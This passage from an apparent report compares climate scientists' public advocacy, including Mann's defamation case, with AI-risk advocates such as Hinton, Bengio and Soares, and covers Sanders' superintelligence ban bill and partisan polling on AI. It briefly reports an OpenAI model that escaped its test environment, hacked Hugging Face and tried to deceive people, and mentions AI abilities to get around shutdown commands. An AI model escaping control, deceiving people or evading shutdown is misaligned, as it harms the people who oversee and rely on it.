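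The jury found that Steyn had defamed Mann, and that Simberg had done so in two of the four statements at issue. The verdict concerned accusations of misconduct, so it did not settle whether every feature of the graph was correct.

The table lists the main decisions on money. The dates after the verdict come mainly from Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc*.

| Date | Decision |
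|---|---|
| 8 February 2024 | Jury awards Mann $1 in compensation from each writer, plus punitive damages of $1 million from Steyn and $1,000 from Simberg |
| January 2025 | Judge orders Mann to pay about $530,000 of National Review's legal costs |
| 4 March 2025 | Judge cuts Steyn's punitive damages to $5,000 |
| 12 March 2025 | Judge sanctions Mann for misconduct at the trial |
| 22 May 2025 | Judge orders Mann to pay $477,350.80 in legal costs to Simberg and the Competitive Enterprise Institute |
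| 22 January 2026 | Judge sets the sanctions at $16,762.82 for Simberg and $11,404.80 for Steyn |

Judge Alfred Irving upheld the verdict but thought $1 million in punitive damages was far too much compared with $1 in compensation. The largest comparable awards he found in other defamation cases were around $100,000, and he judged that this case most resembled one with $5,000 awards. Steyn had proposed $5,000 or less if the court allowed any punitive damages.

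Mann faced large legal bills because a Washington, D.C., law that protects people from lawsuits over public speech lets defendants recover costs when they get claims dismissed, and he had lost some of his claims before the trial (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case*, 2026). In October 2025 he dropped his appeal against National Review, and in return the magazine gave up its claim to costs, which had grown to roughly $541,000, as he announced in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation* (Mann, 2025).

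The sanctions did more harm to Mann's reputation than their size suggests. He had claimed that the posts cost him research grants. His lawyers showed the jury a chart on which his funding dropped from $3.3 million in the four years before the posts to $500,000 in the four years after, but the later figure was $895,215 in his own corrected answers. They also showed a list that included a loss of $9,713,924, which Mann had corrected to $112,000 before the trial.

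In D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motions for Sanctions*, Irving called the misconduct of Mann and his lawyers "extraordinary in its scope, extent, and intent". He refused a new trial because an award of $1 suggested that the inflated figures had not influenced the jury. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Mann denied any wrongdoing by himself or his lawyers, who said they would seek further review. Irving rejected their request to reconsider in his January 2026 *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider*, where he held Mann personally responsible too because Mann could have corrected the figures while testifying.

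Unless an appeal changes these rulings, Steyn and Simberg owe Mann $6,002, and he owes them and the think tank about $505,500. Mann stresses that the jury's finding of defamation stands, and he hopes it will help other scientists. But suing also made his own conduct a subject of the trial. In her opening statement, Simberg's lawyer, Victoria Weatherford, told the jury that Mann could not get a dozen grants right but expected them to trust the complicated statistics behind his graph. His grant records had no bearing on past temperatures, but his mistakes in them made the comparison effective. Opponents can now cite a judge's finding of bad faith, which is far stronger material than the emails.

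Free speech is also an argument against such lawsuits. When the Supreme Court declined to stop the case in 2019, Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He wrote that the dispute went to the heart of the protection for harsh language on important public issues, and that a trial itself burdens a speaker who may turn out to be protected. Scientists have reason to worry about this too, since opponents with more money could sue them over their own harsh words.

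### A speaker's own carbon footprint

Critics of Gore's electricity bill and of the diesel engine on Thunberg's boat used a different accusation, hypocrisy, and audiences care about it.

In online surveys published in 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked Americans to read about a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy, and varied the description of the researcher's own carbon footprint. When the footprint was large, participants found the researcher less credible and were less willing to save energy themselves.

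The same team's 2019 study found that a speaker's large footprint also reduced support for the public policies the speaker recommended. That reaction is harder to justify than ignoring personal advice, because whether a carbon tax would work does not depend on who proposes it. Speakers who had since cut their footprints recovered much of the lost credibility.

These results suggest that the attacks on Gore's house could have reduced his support among people who had not already rejected him. But the participants learned about the footprint just before answering, whereas most people heard about Gore's electricity use from commentators who already opposed him. The damage found in the studies is probably the most that a true accusation of hypocrisy could do, and real campaigns rarely meet those conditions.

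The remedy is also limited, because critics can find something else to attack after a speaker insulates a house or flies less. Mann gave up his post as a vice provost at Penn in September 2025, after criticism of his social media posts about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Climate scientist Michael Mann steps down from administrative role at Penn* (2025). He remained a professor and said the decision was his own. In *Announcement* (Mann, 2025), he explained that his advocacy sometimes conflicted with the nonpartisan role the university expected of an administrator.

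### The effect on other scientists

Surveys of the public leave out scientists who keep quiet after seeing a colleague attacked. Many scientists avoided politics even before Mann's graph. According to the American Institute of Physics, one told an interviewer that he preferred "staying as anonymous as possible" because scientists who enter the political arena lose credibility. Years of emails, investigations and court hearings must have strengthened that view.

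Less prominent researchers still felt threatened after Mann's 2024 victory, according to Inside Climate News' *Michael Mann's $1 Million Defamation Verdict Resonates*. Legal pressure has also reached people who work on climate policy. In August 2026, the law professor Rachel Rothschild defeated a legal attack that, according to Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *August update* (2026), aimed to intimidate her into silence. The fund helps scientists in such cases, so it is not a neutral source.

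Mann told Scientific American in June 2026 that universities, scientific societies and the National Academies should build "an infrastructure for the defense of science", with support for young researchers in particular (Thompson, 2026, *Michael E. Mann*). Such support would address the harm that attacks do to scientists even when the public doesn't believe the accusations. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have turned down interviews or changed subjects to avoid being attacked.

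## Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers who warn about AI

Michael Mann gave up an administrative post because it conflicted with his advocacy, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google for a similar reason. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent decades working on neural networks, programs loosely modeled on the brain that learn from examples and are now the basis of modern AI. Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013 and hired him, and he announced his resignation on 1 May 2023. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him as wanting to discuss safety "without having to worry about how it interacts with Google's business".

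Hinton is the best-known researcher among the public faces of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio gained much of his public role by chairing an international scientific report, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gained much of theirs by writing a popular book.

### An inventor who changed his mind

Hinton told Lazarus in an interview for The Spectator that he used to ignore the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. A Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny shocked him into thinking that digital intelligence might be better than human intelligence. He told the BBC that many copies of one program can learn separately and share their knowledge instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned.

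Two days after his resignation became public, Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he wished he had "a nice simple solution" (Associated Press, *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*). He has since asked governments to make the big companies spend much more on safety research (Tom's Guide, *Why the 'Godfather of AI's' warnings about AI are getting serious attention*). In April 2026 he called for regulation at a conference in Geneva, comparing AI to a fast car with no steering wheel (Okic 2026, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*). By November he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

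These requests are less specific than Hansen's. In 1986 Hansen declined to say what he would do if he were in charge, but he later worked out who should pay a carbon fee and who should receive the money. The clearest exception is a California bill that Hinton and Bengio endorsed in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kotcher's fictional scientist lost no credibility when he called for action without naming a policy, so general requests probably did little harm to Hinton's. However, they give lawmakers no proposal to vote on.

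Hinton reaches television audiences and heads of government. Like Schneider, he relies on metaphors that convey both danger and doubt. He says AI is like a cute tiger cub, and you should worry unless you know it won't turn on you (Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). On 13 November 2026 he spoke in Dublin at the first summit that European Union leaders had devoted to AI. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported his warning about what would happen if people could not control the technology. The other outside speaker was Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. The agenda put competitiveness first (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*), so an invitation to speak is weak evidence of influence on policy.

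Hansen is Hinton's closest counterpart in climate advocacy, because both are expert witnesses who clashed with or left an employer to speak more freely. Unlike Hansen, Hinton helped invent the technology he warns about. When Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for that work, Fortune (2024) compared him to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

Hinton invented part of the technology, which makes him more credible as an expert but also exposes him to criticism that Hansen did not face. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had kept quiet during his decade at the company, especially after it forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. Hinton also kept his investment in Cohere, an AI company, saying that language models had many helpful uses. The investment leaves him open to the kind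 of criticism Gore drew over his electricity bill. Cohere's own chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the models could do.

### Bengio and an international report

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Unlike them, he had not taken a job with a large technology company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He told the Associated Press that he largely shared Hinton's concerns, but that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help.

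At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments agreed to commission the International AI Safety Report, and they chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarizes what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI without recommending particular policies, so it mainly serves officials.

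The report resembles the assessments of the UN climate panel, and Bengio's nearest counterpart is Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who was the panel's first chair. But governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the conclusions later. The experts who write the AI report have the final say over its text, so they can work faster and more freely, but no government has committed itself to their wording.

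Bengio also continues to campaign in his own name while chairing the report. Mann resolved a similar conflict by resigning as vice provost. Because Bengio has kept both roles, people who want to dismiss the report can point to the letters he has signed. The experiments on scientists' advocacy suggest that most of the public would not mind, but officials from a government that opposes regulation might.

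### A book that asks for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself about AI and has no university degree, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. They want an international agreement to stop its development and monitor the powerful computer chips it would need.

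The book reached The New York Times bestseller list, so its argument spread well beyond the specialists who had been reading Yudkowsky online for years. The list ranks books by one week's sales and does not show how many buyers already agreed with the title.

Greta Thunberg is perhaps the closest climate counterpart to Yudkowsky and Soares. All three became prominent without political office and demanded an emergency response, while experts and politicians usually propose gradual measures. But Thunberg told politicians to listen to the scientists, and most climate scientists agreed about the cause of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic than most AI researchers, so they have to persuade people with the argument itself rather than by pointing to a consensus.

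### What other AI researchers expect

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

Other surveys asked researchers what worried them most, and few named extinction. Only 3% did in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

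These results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably worry more about cyberattacks, which are already happening. But the answers vary far more than climate scientists' views did in 1989, when many of Hansen's critics shared his conclusion but objected to his certainty.

### Hansen's 99 percent and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity once superintelligence exists, according to Fortune. His estimate is above the median in the 2023 survey but close to the mean. Like Hansen's 99%, it is easy to quote in headlines, but the two numbers have different bases.

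Hansen calculated his figure from temperature records, so anyone could repeat the work or challenge its assumptions. Hinton has no past cases of superintelligence to work from, so his number expresses the strength of his belief. He has been open about this. When Lazarus asked how likely it was that AI would wipe out billions of people, he stressed how much was unknown. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he gave no figure and spoke of "a significant chance" of extermination.

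Hinton's estimate of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity is also almost impossible to refute. If superintelligence arrives and humanity survives, that won't prove him wrong, because he considered survival more likely than extinction. By contrast, people could check Hansen's temperature forecasts against measurements every year.

Hinton's forecasts with dates are easier to check. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists, and many American hospitals have trouble hiring enough. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of scans. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

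Hinton did not lose access because of the mistake. He won the Nobel Prize eight years later, and European leaders invited him to Dublin two years after that. The mistake could have done more harm to medicine if students or hospitals had followed his advice. It also gave his critics a memorable example of misplaced confidence, though it doesn't show that he always exaggerates. In 2023 he admitted the opposite error, saying he had thought until recently that the danger of machines smarter than people was a long way off.

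Hinton told The Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026). He meant a disaster big enough to make world leaders pay attention, such as an AI-powered attack on energy systems that brings down power grids or the financial system for a long time. If nothing like that happens by the end of 2027, critics will be able to cite this forecast alongside the one about radiologists.

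Hinton may also have to answer for forecasts that headlines attribute to him. On the day of the Dublin summit, the Danish tabloid B.T. ran a headline saying a Nobel-winning professor had warned that AI would kill us in three years (Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*). In the quotation below it, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than us within 10 years. He was frightened because the researcher Paul Christiano, in lectures Hinton had attended, thought it might happen within 18 months. B.T. took the story from The Telegraph, and Hinton may have said more there, but the quotation doesn't forecast deaths or mention three years. The headline was much more definite than the quotation, as many stories about Hansen and the 1988 drought had been more definite than what he said.

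### What studies have measured

No published study seems to have tested the same AI warning from Hinton and from other speakers, so the size of his messenger effect is unknown. The closest thing to a direct test of any of these four researchers comes from an event at Harvard University in March 2026, where Soares spoke. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 13-minute talk, then about 35 minutes in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to Soares, and then audience questions.

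Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both times. The table shows how their answers changed.

| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Raised estimate | Same estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
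| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median moved up by one range. The average rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Newcomers' views changed most, as the least informed respondents' views had during the Kyoto debate.

The study had no control group, and Soares helped write up a test of his own persuasiveness. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. They rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, so people impressed by the talk may have remembered knowing less than they did. The second survey came straight after the discussion, and the effects of climate films had largely faded within a few months.

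In another test, in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious compared how conservatives and liberals in focus groups reacted to AI warnings from company heads and to a real incident. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

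For the second round, the firm replaced the three names with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), and tried to deceive people. The researchers report that this had a sizable effect and that many participants were horrified. The size of the effect is uncertain because they also changed other parts of the script and their summary gives no scores. But the result makes sense, because participants could judge an incident without deciding whether to trust the person describing it. Hot weather similarly helped Hansen in 1988. Participants also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

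The message matters as well as the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and play down reminders of it. If so, a more trusted speaker might not make warnings about extinction more effective.

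General trust is easier to measure than the effect of one speaker. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025 (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*). One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Others trusted sources that included international bodies and AI researchers at universities and nonprofits. This should help Bengio most, since he is a university researcher who chairs an international report, but the published summary includes no ratings for individuals.

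The effect on governments is no clearer. Fortune (2023) wrote in October that the major governments had heard the warnings from Hinton and others "loud and clear", citing Britain's plan for a global AI summit. But in the week Hinton resigned, European lawmakers were already speeding up work on AI rules, and the White House had called in company heads. ChatGPT, released five months earlier, had alarmed politicians on its own.

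### Joint statements

A joint statement does not depend on one person's record, so Hinton's investments and Yudkowsky's lack of a degree matter less when hundreds of others have signed it too.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton and Altman, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Critics called the statement hype that distracted from existing harms, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. The company heads' signatures made it easier to call the statement hype, because companies that warn their products could end the world are also promoting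 how powerful those products are.

Two months later, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a YouGov poll. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Neither survey had an earlier one for comparison, so they show how many people agreed with the statement but not whether it persuaded anyone. Signers could agree on the statement partly because it did not say what to do.

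In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations. Having signers from both sides makes the statement harder to see as one party's position. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. A survey by the institute a few weeks earlier had already found that almost two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe, so the statement cannot have caused that support.

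In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement against Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the center's one-sentence statement on AI risk in 2023. Naming one company gives investors, customers and regulators something specific to respond to. It also exposes disagreement over whether people who fear the technology should help build it, a question the 2023 statement left open. That month Hinton told Kennedy he was glad Anthropic talked about the dangers, but was not convinced by its argument for pressing ahead in case China got there first.

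## Politicians, company heads and young campaigners on AI

Unlike Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who can only ask governments to act, Bernie Sanders can introduce a bill. Sanders, a senator from Vermont, is an independent who votes with the Democrats and has twice run for their presidential nomination. On 3 September 2026 he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His partner in the House is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

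Sanders had been campaigning against the AI industry for months before he and Greg Casar called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) describes the two men as leading voices on the left about job losses from AI. Their call for a ban followed a string of cyberattacks that used AI.

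### The superintelligence bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is far more specific than anything Hinton has asked for. It counts a system as superintelligent if the system matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would also look for dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, much as they could for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face what the sponsors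 call the "corporate death penalty".

The first definition is easier to meet than the usual one because a system would only have to match people. Today's models match people at many tasks, so opponents can argue that the bill would ban products now on sale.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had not become law by early December.

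Sanders and Casar present the ban as part of a fight against the very rich. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Casar wants Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with workers against billionaires. This message could reach voters who distrust billionaires but have never thought about superintelligence, but it also ties the ban to the economic program of the Democratic left. Republicans who have disagreed with Sanders for years about taxes and health care could reject his bill for the same reason many rejected Al Gore's message.

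### Warnings from the right

Some Republicans also want limits on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from Donald Trump's budget bill that would have held back state regulation of AI for years. That autumn Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing of the most advanced models before release. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, co-sponsors a bill to protect minors from chatbots. Sanders and Britt have each warned about people turning to machines for emotional support, according to Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*.

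The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. A column in The Blaze, which Beck founded, argues that the left distrusts AI companies because it has long been wary of corporate power, while the right learned to distrust them in fights over censorship on social media. It also cites warnings from inside the industry, including Elon Musk's remark that there may be "only a 20% chance of annihilation".

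Religious leaders have also spoken about AI. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that the Church now faced a similar challenge from AI. That month two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter asking Trump to make sure that people stayed in control of AI.

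Most of these speakers talk about children, work or human dignity more than extinction, and none has Trump's influence over Republican voters. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Republican voters therefore hear conflicting messages from their own side.

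### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party has made AI its own issue. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party.

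Other polls also suggest that voters are undecided. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% called both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that the Democrats had a small advantage in trust in October, but many people were unsure or trusted neither party. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its result is close to the Associated Press result.

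Voters who have to choose a party on AI tend to pick the one they usually support. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of registered voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, so almost everyone chose a party. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own. The four in ten voters who trust neither party may therefore be less independent on AI than they seem.

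In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% considered it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who pay little attention to an issue have heard little about where the parties stand on it, which may be why so many see no difference between the parties on AI.

### Opinion by party since 2023

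In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The share of all adults who felt this way hardly changed, at 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Democrats must therefore have become more concerned and Republicans less.

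Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI might end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Similarly, the partisan gap over whether global warming had begun grew in its first decade mostly because Democrats' views changed.

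The size of the gap depends on the question. The table adds recent results from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026). The figures are percentages of each party's supporters.

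| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 2026 | 85 | 84 | 1 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| The government should regulate AI more | October 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 | Navigator Research |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 | YouGov |

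The Wisconsin researchers call AI a relatively nonpartisan issue, but they counted anyone who considered it even somewhat risky. Nearly everybody does, so their measure doesn't distinguish mild concern from alarm. YouGov counted only people who called the risks very serious, and Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to say so. Clearer Thinking analyzed data from October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. The partisan gap may have opened since then, or an overall score may not show it.

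Support for AI rules is less partisan than alarm about AI. In a September poll, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and only 9% did not, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opponents are so few that they must be a minority in both parties. Republicans were still the political group most likely to trust companies to use AI responsibly, but the share who did fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop in any political group, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

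### Signs of party cues

Views of government regulators seem to depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) is about confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI, and uses a survey from February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. Democrats probably doubted his officials more than they doubted regulation, since in October they still favored more regulation than Republicans did.

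The reputations of AI companies have also become more partisan. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but by 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some of his supporters. But Republicans don't seem to simply copy his view of each company. Anthropic angered his administration by refusing to let it use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, yet Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by just 1 point. Many voters may not have followed that dispute, or may have liked the company's position.

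A poll for Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, came closer to testing a party cue. The pollsters first described a bill in Congress that would stop states from passing their own AI laws, without saying who proposed it. Among Democrats, 57% opposed the bill and 30% supported it. The pollsters then told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the main people behind it, and asked what Democratic leaders should do. Of these, 71% wanted the leaders to oppose the bill and 14% wanted them to support it.

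The increase is consistent with Trump's name acting as an out-group cue, but the two questions were different. Some Democrats might want their leaders to oppose a bill that they have no strong view on themselves. The same people also answered both questions, and the pollsters did not ask Republicans the second one. A survey experiment could test this explanation by showing everyone the same bill, randomly attributed to Trump, Sanders or nobody.

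The clearest evidence against strong party cues is that conservatives have not followed Trump on the danger of AI. Their concern about AI ending humanity was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, although he had spent much of his time back in office encouraging the industry, and 61% of Republicans want more regulation. The rise in concern among liberals is hard to credit to Sanders, because it was measured between two dates and he called for his ban only near the end of that period. Liberals might equally have been reacting to Trump, news about AI, or statements by the companies' own leaders.

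### Company heads who warn about their own products

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all say that AI could be catastrophic, and they continue to build it. According to The Blaze, Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 25%. Climate advocates had no counterpart to these executives. In the 1990s oil companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on global warming, and their chief executives did not publicly warn that their product might kill everyone.

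In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that, on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, technology executives also urged the United Nations to act. Trump was therefore resisting calls for oversight from the companies it would apply to.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none. Yet many seem to believe the executives' warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most respondents to a Politico poll accepted that the technology could destroy humanity. In May, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted one of Musk's warnings to respondents. The warning resonated with many of them, but a majority did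 not trust Musk to manage the risk.

Respondents can consistently believe a chief executive's warning about AI and still think he is the wrong person to handle the danger. People often believe statements that go against the speaker's interest, and a chief executive who calls his product dangerous seems to be making one. Others hear the same warning as advertising, as critics of the 2023 statement on extinction did. The polls can't show how many people the executives persuaded, because respondents had also read about AI systems escaping their developers' control. In Engagious's focus groups, an account of such an incident seemed to work better than quotations from Musk, Altman and Amodei.

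The ratings of individual executives are less reliable than the general picture. In August, CNBC published a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 on whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35%. Altman had 31%, Musk 30% and Amodei 24%, according to TechSpot. This looks like a poor result for Amodei, who has made warnings about AI a large part of his public role.

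But respondents seem to have had only two choices. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Altman and 70% did not trust Musk, which leaves no room for people with no opinion. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have answered "don't trust". In April, 31% of adults were not familiar even with Altman, while 18% viewed him favorably and 28% unfavorably, according to *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (Verasight, 2026). Amodei's low score may mostly reflect how few young people know his name.

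Warnings about jobs may be reaching more people than warnings about extinction. Slingshot also told respondents about Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years, and 48% responded with fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI. Axios thinks such forecasts by executives are adding to Americans' apprehension. They may also be helping Sanders, who uses the threat to jobs as an argument against the companies.

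The executives also face a more serious version of the problem Gore had with his electricity bill. His energy use had almost no effect on the climate, while an AI company that warns about the technology helps to create the danger. The executives answer that less careful competitors would otherwise build the technology first. Even if that is true, it isn't a reason to let the companies judge their own safety, and most Americans don't want that. Navigator found that the public's first choice to regulate AI was independent experts from outside government and industry.

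Some employees of AI companies have gone further than their bosses. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Audiences may find it harder to accuse such employees of advertising, since they know the technology firsthand and are asking for a law that would stop some of their own work, but the public hardly knows them.

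### Sneha Revanur and Encode

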